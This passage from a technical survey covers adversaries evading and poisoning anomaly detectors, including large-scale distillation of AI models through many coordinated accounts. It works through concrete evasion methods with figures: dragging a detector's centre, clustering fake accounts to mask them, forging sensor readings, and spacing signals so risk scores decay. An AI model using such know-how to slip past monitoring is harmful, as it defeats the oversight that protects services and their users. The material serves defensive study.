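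Linking accounts can wrongly group unrelated users. Some accounts in Alibaba's other pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so shared infrastructure may show only that several parties use the same reseller. Honest customers can also look coordinated. If a university paid for 200 researchers' accounts with one card, and they all ran similar analyses before the same conference deadline, they would match several of the signals that Anthropic lists.

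An adversary can also split a campaign between companies. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that the Chinese developers deliberately spread their work over several providers and platforms, and switched automatically when one route was blocked, so that no single company could see all of it. This gives each provider a smaller $C$ in the formula. The agencies recommend that AI developers, cloud platforms and resellers combine their records to find such campaigns, and Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other developers and cloud providers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes both investigations of coordinated extraction and classifiers that screen individual requests.

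Anthropic said that early evidence from its newer safeguards showed a fall of around 90% to 99% in the amount of data harvested, and that it often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign's start, IBTimes UK reports. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the fall could also mean that some imitators have become harder to find. Others may have switched to other services. Anonymous sources in the same article said that the restrictions pushed the Chinese developers towards OpenAI's models, which they considered less well defended.

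## Can an adversary change what counts as typical?

A detector that never changes goes out of date. Traffic varies with the time of day, customers' habits change, and a profile that was rare in January may be common by June. Operators therefore refit the detector on recent records, usually without checking them by hand. Kloft and Laskov describe how an adversary can exploit this. He can't edit or delete the training data, but he can add to it by using the service. Any of his records that the detector accepts then count as evidence of what is typical.

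### Dragging the centre

Kloft and Laskov calculated how far an adversary can shift the average used by the centroid detector, which accepts any profile within a distance $r$ of that average. Their version updates the average after each accepted unit, ignores rejected units, and keeps $r$ fixed. To make it accept a profile that lies $3r$ from the average, the adversary has to move the average $2r$ towards that profile.

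His best unit lies on the line from the centre to the target, right at the edge of the accepted region. The detector would reject anything further out, and anything closer in would move the centre less. If the average covers a window of $n$ units, and each new unit $x$ replaces one at the current average $c$, the new centre is

$$c' = c+\frac{x-c}{n}.$$

The distance from $c$ to $x$ is $r$, so the centre moves by $r/n$. With a window of 100, each unit moves the centre by $r/100$, so a shift of $2r$ takes 200 units, none of which sets off an alarm. This agrees with Kloft and Laskov's theorem that the shift after $i$ adversarial units, measured in radii, is $D_i=i/n$.

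If the detector never drops old data, each new unit counts for less than the one before. The theorem for this case gives

$$D_i\le\ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad i\ge n\,(e^{D_i}-1).$$

Starting from 100 benign units, a shift of $2r$ now takes about 640 adversarial units instead of 200, and a shift of $4r$ takes about 5,400 instead of 400. But a detector that never discards data also adapts more and more slowly to genuine changes, which are the reason for refitting it.

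Changing which unit leaves the window doesn't solve the problem. Dropping a random unit gives the same shift on average. Dropping the oldest unit makes the attack faster, because the benign units that were holding the centre in place leave first. If those units average out at the original centre, the adversary needs only 117 units to shift it by $2r$. Kloft and Laskov also simulated dropping the new unit's nearest neighbour, which should keep the window varied. This slowed the attack when there were few features, but with 100 features the attack went faster than $i/n$.

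### When benign units pull the centre back

These figures are for the case where every unit comes from the adversary. That is realistic if the detector keeps a separate reference for each account and the adversary opened the account. On a shared service, benign units keep arriving and pull the centre back.

Let $v$ be the adversary's share of the units, and suppose he has already moved the centre by a distance $s$. Each of his units moves it a further $r/n$, and each benign unit moves it back by $s/n$ on average. The two effects balance when $vr=(1-v)s$, which gives

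$$s=r\,\frac{v}{1-v}.$$

With 10% of the traffic, the shift levels off at about $0.11r$. To reach $2r$, the adversary would need two thirds of the traffic. Kloft and Laskov's theorem has the same limit and adds how quickly the average shift approaches it:

$$E(D_i)=\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1-v}{n}\right)^{i}\right]\frac{v}{1-v}.$$

Here $i$ counts all units, benign and adversarial. The centre's limit doesn't depend on the window size $n$, but a window of 10,000 makes the attack about 100 times slower than a window of 100.

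The theorem assumes that the detector accepts every benign unit. In fact, as the centre moves, benign units on the far side fall outside the accepted region and stop pulling it back. Kloft and Laskov deal with this by capping the false positive rate at $\alpha$. If the rate exceeds the cap, the operator restores a safe earlier version and suspends updates. The average shift is then at most

$$r\,\frac{v+\alpha(1-v)}{(1-v)(1-\alpha)}.$$

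For a 10% share and a cap of 0.5%, that is $0.117r$, only slightly more than before.

Kloft and Laskov tested their results on 2,950 real web requests and 20 classes of attack on web servers. The detector counted the three-byte sequences in each request. The attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region, partly because the researchers had made everything except the malicious content match ordinary requests. According to the formula, an adversary would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to get these attacks accepted. The researchers simulated one of the hardest attacks, which had a predicted share of 15.2%, and it failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

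In another test, the adversary controlled the whole stream and the detector dropped nearest neighbours from a window of 250 requests. All 20 attacks succeeded within about 88 requests, or 35% of the window's size.

The critical traffic shares protect large services more than small ones, because an attacker must send more requests to reach them. They amount to between 58 and about 180 extra requests a day on a server with 1,000 genuine daily requests, and between about 580,000 and 1.8 million on the service with 10 million. The experiment also used attacks that started close to the boundary. An attack that started a full radius outside it would need to make up half of all traffic.

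### Accounts that vouch for one another

An adversary can give a KDE or nearest-neighbour detector a new cluster, although neither has a single centre to move. Zohrevand and Glässer use the term "masking" for cases where one anomaly hides another that would have stood out alone. The reverse is "swamping", where other data points make a normal one look anomalous.

In the earlier example, 100 genuine accounts form two clusters centred at 0 and 10, and the detector scores each account by the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour. If an adversary adds five near-identical fraudulent accounts in the gap at 5, each has only four fraudulent neighbours, so its fifth-nearest neighbour is a genuine account about 2.7 away. That is well above the 1.1 for the outermost genuine accounts, so the detector flags all five. If the adversary adds a sixth, every fraudulent account has five neighbours at almost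 no distance, and the detector rates all six as more typical than any genuine account.

If the operator used the fiftieth neighbour instead, the adversary would need 51 accounts. But the detector would also treat any genuine group of fewer than 51 customers as isolated, such as a small research team whose members all use the service in the same unusual way.

A KDE gains a new mode at 5. With a bandwidth of 0.41 and a threshold that flags 1% of genuine accounts, two near-identical accounts narrowly miss the threshold and three pass, even though each account's score leaves out its own bump. With more data, the adversary needs a smaller share of the accounts, because Silverman's rule gives narrower, taller bumps. With 10,000 genuine accounts, about 33 fraudulent ones are enough, which lowers the share from about 3% to 0.3%. The fraudulent networks in the previous section had thousands of accounts.

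All this assumes that the operator refits on every recent record. If he refits only on accepted ones, the three accounts at 5 never enter the reference data. The adversary can still reach 5 in steps, much as he did with the centroid. He places three accounts at the edge of a cluster, waits for the next refit to extend the accepted region, and places three more at the new edge. If the threshold and bandwidth stay fixed, the gap at 5 becomes acceptable after five rounds. Refitting only on accepted records therefore slows the attack and raises the number of accounts it needs from three to 15, but doesn't prevent it.

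Suppose the operator always flags the lowest 1% of scores. Once the fraudulent accounts no longer have low scores, genuine customers with unusual profiles take their place in that 1% and are wrongly flagged, an error called swamping.

### Giving doubtful units less weight

Kim and Scott (2011), in *Robust Kernel Density Estimation*, try to reduce the effect of contamination by giving the bumps unequal weights:

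$$\hat f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,K_h(x-x_i),\qquad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

Here $K_h$ is a bump of bandwidth $h$. An ordinary KDE gives every bump the weight $1/n$. Such a plain average minimises the sum of squared distances to the things averaged, and squaring gives distant items a lot of influence. Kim and Scott replace the square with a function that grows more slowly at large distances. The distance $d_i$ between bump $i$ and the whole estimate satisfies

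$$d_i^2=K_h(0)-2\hat f(x_i)+\lVert\hat f\rVert^2.$$

The first and last terms are the same for every unit, so $d_i$ is large when the density at $x_i$ is low. The algorithm computes these distances, lowers the weights of units in sparse regions, recomputes the density, and repeats until the weights stop changing. With the settings in Kim and Scott's experiments, roughly the most distant 15% of units start with zero weight.

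In the example with 100 genuine accounts, this works against three fraudulent accounts at 5. Their density is among the lowest 15%, so they lose their weight and the new mode disappears. It fails against 20 near-identical accounts at 5, because the density there is then slightly higher than at the centres of the genuine clusters. The fraudulent accounts therefore get full weight, although they make up only a sixth of the records.

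Kim and Scott state that, for their method to work, the contaminating units must be a minority, must lie mostly where benign units don't, and must not be too concentrated, or they may look like a genuine mode. An adversary who copies one working account many times violates the last condition, even if unintentionally.

They compared the robust and ordinary estimates as anomaly detectors on 15 standard data sets, treating one class of data as benign and adding units from another as contamination. The robust version was significantly better when the added units numbered at least 20% of the benign ones. With 5% contamination or none, the ordinary KDE did better overall, though not significantly. One likely reason is that the robust version also discards rare benign units, such as the translator. A service with 100 malicious requests in 10 million has little to gain from the robust version unless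 an adversary is heavily contaminating the records.

Humbert, Le Bars and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Kernel Density Estimation with Median-of-Means principle*, tested Kim and Scott's method on a harder case. They drew 1,000 benign units from two normal clusters and added a tight group of contaminating units, either between the clusters or on top of one. The method estimated the density badly when the group sat on a cluster. Humbert and colleagues suggest this happened because the method lowered the weights of the units in the sparsest places, which here were benign.

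Their own method randomly splits the records into blocks, computes a KDE from each block, and takes the median of these estimates at every profile. If there are more than twice as many blocks as contaminating units, most blocks contain none, so the median stays within the range of the estimates from clean blocks, wherever the contamination lies. *Median of Forests for Robust Density Estimation* (2025) uses the same principle with a different density estimator.

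This guarantee is useful when contamination is rare. With 100 contaminating records among 10 million, 201 blocks would hold about 50,000 records each. If 10% of the records are contaminating, however, each block must hold fewer than five, and collecting more records doesn't change that if the share stays the same. In the simulations, Humbert and colleagues chose the number of blocks by comparing the result with the true density, which an operator doesn't know.

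When the group of contaminating units sat on a benign cluster, their method estimated the density better than the others. But every method, including theirs, detected those units very poorly, as any density threshold would in the middle of a benign cluster.

### How often to refit

An operator who rarely refits the detector gives an adversary fewer chances to shift the reference, but false alarms increase as genuine users change. Suppose a feature is normally distributed and the detector flags the 1% of units furthest from the mean. If the mean moves by half a standard deviation and the operator doesn't refit, the false positive rate doubles to 2%. If the mean moves by a full standard deviation, the rate rises to 5.8%. At that rate, the service with 10 million requests a day would go from 100,000 false alarms a day to more than 570,000.

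If genuine behaviour moves by a small distance $g$ with each new unit, a centroid detector whose centre has window $n$ trails it by about $ng$. An adversary who controls the stream needs $n$ units to shift the centre by one radius. A window ten times as long therefore makes him supply ten times as many units for the same shift, but it also makes the lag about ten times as large. Kloft and Laskov recommend a large window as a compromise. Against an adversary with a steady share of the traffic, a large window only delays him, since the limit on how far he can shift the centre stays the same.

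They also suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, and adding it to the reference once the operator has a reliable estimate of the false positive rate and that rate is acceptable. They could measure the rate in their experiment because they had set aside 500 requests known to be benign. An operator would need analysts to keep supplying such examples, and old ones go out of date. Genuine changes in behaviour also raise the false positive rate, so the safeguard may suspend updates when they are most needed.

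Some operators use a drift detector, a separate program that prompts a refit when it detects a change in the data. A drift alarm doesn't reveal who caused the change. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested a drift detector on network traffic from internet-connected devices, where an adversary had altered the labels on training examples. The alarms didn't clearly overlap with the altered examples, and the paper warns against treating drift as proof of poisoning. An adversary can also target the drift detector. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, found that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against the drift detectors used alongside them, so testing only the classifier doesn't show how the pair will behave.

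Keeping old data is not always safer either. *METANOIA* (2025) presents an intrusion detector that learns continually and replays earlier activity so it doesn't forget what it has learned. The paper acknowledges that this makes the detector more sensitive to poisoning, presumably because it trains again on any malicious activity in the replayed records. But contaminating the training data doesn't always hide an attack. *METANOIA* cites a test in which another detector, ShadeWatcher, still detected an attack after researchers had put a day of attack data into its training records.

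The hardest case for any refitting schedule is a new group that appears suddenly. Suppose a service launches a product and gains 200 customers whose records fall in the gap between the two old clusters. If the operator refits only on accepted records, the detector keeps flagging all 200 until somebody adds them by hand. Refitting on all records stops the alarms at the next refit, but it would also stop them for 200 fraudulent accounts with the same profiles.

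## What makes imitation more costly?

An operator who can't tell 200 new customers from 200 fraudulent accounts may still be able to force the adversary to do less harm per account, or to spend time and money making the accounts look ordinary. Every defence that does this also burdens benign users or the operator.

### Drawing the boundary more tightly

Biggio and colleagues found that their classifiers accepted files that resembled nothing benign, so they advise operators to enclose benign units more tightly. This has little downside at first, because it only excludes empty space, as when a density estimate replaces the centroid detector in the example of light and batch users. *IDSMorph*, the traffic detector from the first section, draws a separate boundary for each network service. When its designers used a single shared boundary instead, performance fell by almost 30 points on a 100-point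 scale.

Once the accepted region contains no empty space, tightening it further means rejecting benign inputs. Suppose a cluster has two independent, normally distributed features, and the operator accepts everything within $r$ standard deviations of the centre. The false positive rate is then $e^{-r^2/2}$, so reducing the radius from 3.03 to 2.15 raises the rate from 1% to 10%.

If one feature is daily requests, with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200, tightening the threshold cuts the most an adversary can send by 11%, from about 1,607 to 1,429. The service with 10 million requests a day then gets a million false alarms instead of 100,000. The test of PAYL showed a similarly poor trade-off. An imitator who doesn't need the extra volume can move towards the centre of the distribution, where no threshold with a tolerable false alarm rate will detect him.

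### Measuring what the adversary can't freely set

Imitating typical inputs is harder when the detector uses features that an attacker can't change without also changing what the attack achieves. For example, a thief who wants a large file has to transfer a lot of data, but can have the program doing the transfer report any browser name.

Physical systems have many such features. In a water network, pump speed, flow, pressure and tank level depend on one another. An attacker who has tampered with a pump can falsify the readings sent to the control room, but a false reading may then contradict the genuine ones. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, tested how much protection this gives. They attacked a detector from earlier work that uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained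 to reproduce normal readings. If $x_i$ is the reading from sensor $i$ and $\hat x_i$ is the network's reconstruction, the detector computes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat x_i)^2$$

and raises an alarm when the average over a short window is too high. This error plays the part that low density plays elsewhere.

The simplest way to hide an attack is to replay readings recorded on a normal day. Unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the readings, this caused more alarms than leaving the attack unhidden, because the replayed values were inconsistent with the rest. Erba and colleagues then designed two better attacks. In the first, the attacker knows the detector. He repeatedly takes the reading with the largest error and tries other values from that sensor's normal range until the total error is low enough. In the second, he only observes normal traffic, trains his own autoencoder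 on it, and uses that to turn abnormal readings into plausible ones.

On data from a real water-distribution testbed, altering 4 of 82 sensors cut the share of attack readings detected from 68% to 12%. Averaging the error over all sensors probably helped the attacker. If four sensors have a squared error of 1 and the other 78 have 0.01, the average is 0.058, and reducing those four errors to 0.01 brings the average down to 0.01.

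The physical constraints therefore stopped an attacker who copied old readings but not one who had learned how the readings relate to each other. Authenticating the sensor signals would give stronger protection, because the attacker could no longer forge them in transit. The plant would bear the cost, since its equipment may be decades old and support neither authentication nor encryption. An attacker could respond by breaking into the computer that runs the detector and changing the readings after they arrive.

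### Comparing a unit with its own role or history

As an earlier section showed, a stolen account can look typical of the population and still be unusual for its owner. *ProvAgent* applies this idea to the programs, files and network connections on a computer. It identifies programs and files by name, and connections by port number. A neural network turns each one's activity into a point, and is trained to place points with the same identity close together. For each identity $c$, the detector stores the average $\mu_c$ of its benign points and the smallest radius $R_c$ around $\mu_c$ that contains a chosen share of them, such as 98%.

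The detector works like the centroid detector, but with one centre per identity. It raises an alarm if a point lies outside the radius for its own identity, or closer to another identity's centre than to its own. Suppose a process called nginx, a web server, starts searching through files the way the find utility does. Its point moves towards the centre for find, and the analyst can see which program it resembles.

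The designers tested it on recorded activity from a security exercise run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. They used a published attack tool that surrounds malicious activity with benign-looking structure and had already fooled several other detectors. They report that detection remained stable, but show the result only as a graph. On the same data without mimicry, the detector found 19 attack-related items, missed 53 and raised 1,941 false alarms. About 1% of its alarms were real, and an attacker could expect most items to go undetected without imitating anything. The designers also used the tool ready-made, without adapting the attack to this detector.

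Roles that naturally resemble each other cause false alarms. The utilities mv, which moves files, and sleep, which just waits, make almost the same system calls, and the detector confuses them. Whoever starts a program can usually choose its name, so an attacker who wants to copy files could name his tool after a backup program. He would then have to copy files roughly as that program does.

*Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (Pandey, Singh and Pathak, 2026) compares each cloud account with its own history. Its risk score combines eight features, including login time, request rate and the reputation of the network address, with a small contribution from an Isolation Forest, a detector that rates a record as anomalous if a few random splits of the data separate it from the rest. The system requests a second form of authentication when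 the score is from 50 to 80 and restricts the session when it is higher.

In the mimicry test, the attacker had stolen valid credentials and watched the owner for 72 hours. The detector caught 235 of 280 attempts, or 83.9%, the lowest rate among four kinds of attack. In all 45 misses, the attacker matched the owner's login times, connected from the right country and kept to 80% of the owner's average request rate. All the misses occurred in the first seven days of the owner's recorded history, before the detector had enough data to recognise small deviations.

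These numbers come from the designers' own simulation, and there are reasons to distrust them even as simulation results. Pandey and colleagues generated all 8,500 records and assigned the labels from ranges of the same risk score that the detector uses. They say they tested on a held-out fifth of the data, which should contain about 255 attacks, but they report results for 1,275 attacks, the number in the entire data set. They call their results indicative and recommend testing on real data.

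Most of the "caught" imitators would also have faced only a second authentication request. Their scores averaged 63.4 with a standard deviation of 8.9, so if the scores were normally distributed, only about 3% would have reached the level at which the detector restricts a session.

Comparing activity with past behaviour can also flag legitimate users whose habits change. The detector initially flagged 6.7% of benign activity. About 38% of those false alarms came from people travelling abroad, another 31% from automated software deployment, and about 21% from administrators working at night. Travel notices, separate rules for automated accounts and declared maintenance periods reduced the false alarm rate to 4.1%. However, if staff can file their own travel notices, someone using a stolen account may be able to file one too.

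To reduce misses, Pandey and colleagues propose stricter rules during an account's first 21 days. They estimate that this and two other changes would let fewer than 8% of imitators through, but they haven't tested them. Every new employee would face extra checks for three weeks. An attacker would do better to steal an older account, preferably one whose owner is so active that 80% of the normal rate is enough for the attack.

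### Looking at how events fit together

A single convincing connection may still belong to an unconvincing sequence. *IDSMorph* therefore compares each network connection with up to four references:

- other connections to the same service
- connections to similar services on other servers
- the sequences of connections that clients make to that service
- the sequences that clients make across all services

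For each reference, the detector treats the centre of the largest group of similar cases as normal. It raises an alarm if a connection, or the client behind it, is too far from even one of these centres, so an imitator has to stay close to all of them at once.

The designers also wrote the imitations used in their tests, including the one that copied users' interactions and lowered the detector's F1 score by less than 3 points. The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real. In another of their tests, which used three ways of disguising traffic, competing detectors lost more than 66 points and theirs lost less than 2. The designers warn that coordinated imitation across services could remove the remaining evidence.

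They did run one test in which a red team, hired or assigned to play the attacker, chose its own methods and timing. Over a month in a research organisation's network, the detector found almost all of the attacks with almost no false alarms. The detected attacks included encrypted data theft and malware that contacted its controllers only at long intervals, but the paper doesn't report that the team tried to imitate other clients' patterns of use.

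Using several references makes benign users more likely to look anomalous. If four references each flag a different 1% of connections, together they flag 4%. Performance also depends on how the operator groups connections into services. The F1 score was 99.9 at the best similarity threshold tested, but 91.0 at a slightly looser one and 96.0 at a slightly stricter one. Because the method treats the largest group as normal, an adversary who supplies most of a service's traffic can become the reference for that service. Comparing the service with similar ones elsewhere helps only if the adversary doesn't dominate those too.

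Relations can also connect weak signs that would not justify an alarm separately. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulates a large company's computer systems and gives each person, device and service a risk $r$. A new signal of weight $w$ changes it to

$$r' = 1-(1-r)(1-w).$$

Two signals of weight 0.5 in quick succession raise the risk from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, which is above the alarm level of 0.7. The detector also passes 40% of each signal's weight to linked items, for example from a laptop to its owner. Sharing risk this way raised the detection rate for attacks that crossed several systems from 62% to 81%, with the same signals and at most ten false positives a day.

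An attacker can respond by waiting. Risk halves every six hours, so if he leaves six hours between the two signals, the first has shrunk to 0.25 and the second brings the total to only 0.625. Waiting delays his attack, and a slower decay would make him wait longer but would also let more unrelated benign events add up.

Canale built both the detectors and the simulated company, in which every system keeps logs and the links between them are normally complete. He describes the positive results as best cases. A real authentication log from Los Alamos National Laboratory lacked those links, and his detectors found red-team activity in it within the false-alarm limit only once.

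### Inspecting at random

An adversary who knows a fixed threshold knows exactly how far he can depart from typical inputs without being flagged. If the operator instead inspects units with a probability that depends on their profile, even an adversary who knows every probability cannot be sure whether he will be caught.

Petrova and colleagues treat this as a game. The operator chooses an inspection probability $c(x)$ for each profile $x$, subject to a limit $\phi$ on the average share of benign units inspected. The adversary then picks the profile with the highest expected reward. The operator's problem is

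$$\min_c\;\max_x\;(1-c(x))\,R(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{benign}}[c(x)]\le\phi,$$

where $R(x)$ is the adversary's reward if nobody inspects him. To hold his expected reward to at most $V$, the operator needs $(1-c(x))R(x)\le V$ for every profile. The smallest inspection probability that achieves this is

$$c(x)=\max\left\{1-\frac{V}{R(x)},\,0\right\}.$$

The operator lowers $V$ until the inspections of benign units use up the limit $\phi$.

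Suppose 90% of customers upload 1 gigabyte a day, 10% upload 10 gigabytes, and the operator may inspect 5% of benign customers. A fixed threshold can't flag the heavy users, because that would mean inspecting 10% of customers, so a thief can take 10 gigabytes a day without being inspected. With random inspection, the operator can set $V$ to 5, which means inspecting heavy users half the time and never inspecting light users. The thief's expected take falls to 5 gigabytes a day, whether he takes 10 with a 50% chance of inspection or 5 with no chance of it.

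The calculation is harder when the thief's activity mixes with the account owner's, because the operator sees only the total. For that case, Petrova and colleagues train a neural network in rounds. In each round, they search for the adversary's best action against the current network, then adjust the network to inspect that action more often while keeping false positives near the limit. The final detector may switch at random between two trained networks, one too strict and one too lenient, so that together they meet the limit.

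The trained detector from the DNS test described earlier limited the adversary's best expected reward to about 59, compared with 86 for the best of four standard detectors. The adversary was simulated, and the researchers estimated his best action from 30,000 sampled ones, so a better search might find a more rewarding attack.

They also tried dividing the space of profiles into a grid and solving the game by linear programming. As is usual with grids, this scaled poorly with the number of features. With one feature they could use 1,000 steps, but with five they could use only four steps per feature, and with ten the program didn't finish within 24 hours. The neural network handled 20 features on artificial data.

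Random inspection falls mainly on heavy users. In the example, they face an inspection every other day on average, while nine tenths of customers face none. The operator also has to know what the adversary wants, because an adversary who values something else can choose profiles that the operator rarely inspects. In the model, a failed attempt gains the adversary nothing but also loses him nothing, so an adversary with a thousand cheap accounts can keep trying, and half his attempts will succeed.

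### Making each account cost something

Identity checks, deposits and waiting periods limit how many accounts an adversary can hold and make banned accounts harder to replace. They don't help the operator recognise an imitation.

Suppose setting up an account costs an adversary $k$, the account sends $q$ queries a day, and the operator bans it after $L$ days. The set-up cost per query is

$$\frac{k}{qL}.$$

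Accounts in the relay that Anthropic described sent an average of six queries a day. If setting up such an account costs \$20, an assumed figure, and the account lasts ten days, the adversary pays 33 cents per query. An honest customer who pays the same \$20 and sends six queries a day for two years pays less than half a cent per query. If the operator bans the fraudulent account after one day, the adversary's cost rises to \$3.33 per query.

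An adversary with fewer accounts must also use each one more heavily to send the same total number of queries. In the earlier example, a campaign had 300 accounts, each sending 100 queries a day, 10 of them for extraction. With only 30 accounts, each would have to send 1,000 queries a day. If 10% of those are still for extraction, the signal $r^2n$ in one account's daily queries rises from 1 to 10. By Liu and colleagues' figures, that raises the detection rate from about 5% to between 74% and 94%.

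The operator can save the strictest checks for cases where they matter most. Pandey and colleagues' design does this with a second authentication request, and they also propose stricter rules for new access keys. The second request works against a thief who has only a stolen key, but not against one who also controls the owner's phone. Pandey and colleagues report how many attempts were flagged, but not how many imitators could have passed the second request.

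Checks at sign-up delay honest customers and can exclude people who don't have the required documents or payment card. An adversary can get around these checks by buying verified accounts, paying people to open accounts, or sending his queries through a reseller. A stolen account is especially useful because it comes with a verified identity and a believable history. The operator then has to rely on comparing new activity with that history, which fails if the thief has studied the owner well enough.

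### Testing a detector against imitation

A test should use an adversary who knows the detector and tries to defeat it. An existing attack may fail only because it has not been adjusted, as happened at first with Biggio and colleagues' neural network, so testers should try several searches and report the most successful one. They should also check that the altered unit still does what the adversary wants.

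The test must also include the operator's false-alarm limit. Canale ranks alerts by score and counts how many attacks a detector finds before it exceeds ten false positives a day. The table compares this count with each detector's result at its own setting. "Graph fusion" shares risk between linked items, and the tuned version suppresses rules that keep firing on ordinary activity.

| Detector | False positives a day, own setting | Attacks found, own setting | Attacks found within 10 false positives a day |
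|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack patterns | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Graph fusion | 688 | 76% | 18% |
| Comparison with past behaviour | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Isolation Forest | 270 | 36% | 3% |
| Tuned graph fusion | 19 | 71% | 71% |

Without the last column, the list of known patterns would look slightly better than tuned graph fusion. The simulated company produced about 415,000 events a day, so ten false positives a day amount to one per 41,500 events. At that rate, the Isolation Forest found 3% of attacks, but it found 91% in Pandey and colleagues' synthetic data. The two tests used different simulations and attacks, and they also allowed different numbers of false alarms.

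The tester has to fix the threshold before seeing the test data, or he may choose one that happens to suit it. Canale set thresholds in some simulated worlds and scored the detectors in others. He also held back some types of attack while tuning the system. His complete system, which added a language model to review some alerts, found 61% of attacks in three worlds and 57% in three new ones, but only 17% of the attack types it had not been tuned for. The last figure is the relevant one when an adversary invents a new method.

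Verifying a low false positive rate takes a lot of benign data. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false alarms among $n$ independent benign units is $(1-f)^n$, which drops below 5% when $f$ exceeds about $3/n$. Pandey and colleagues' held-out set should contain about 1,445 benign records. Even if the detector had flagged none of them, the test could have shown only that the rate was probably below about 0.2%. On the service with 10 million requests a day, a rate of 0.2% would produce 20,000 false alarms a day. The rate should also be measured separately for groups such as new customers and heavy users, because a small group can have a high rate even when the average is low.

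The detection rate alone doesn't show how much imitation hindered the adversary. Earlier sections measured this by image distortion, dummy queries and lost training gains, and Petrova and colleagues measure it by expected reward. For stolen accounts, a natural measure is the number of requests the thief makes before somebody stops him, averaged over all his attempts.

Pandey and colleagues give an example of a user who normally makes 201 requests an hour and a thief who makes 847. If the detector restricts the thief after 0.8 minutes, the detection time they report, he makes about 11 requests. An imitator who stays at 80% of the user's rate makes only 161 an hour, but if nobody notices him, he makes about 1,500 in a working day.
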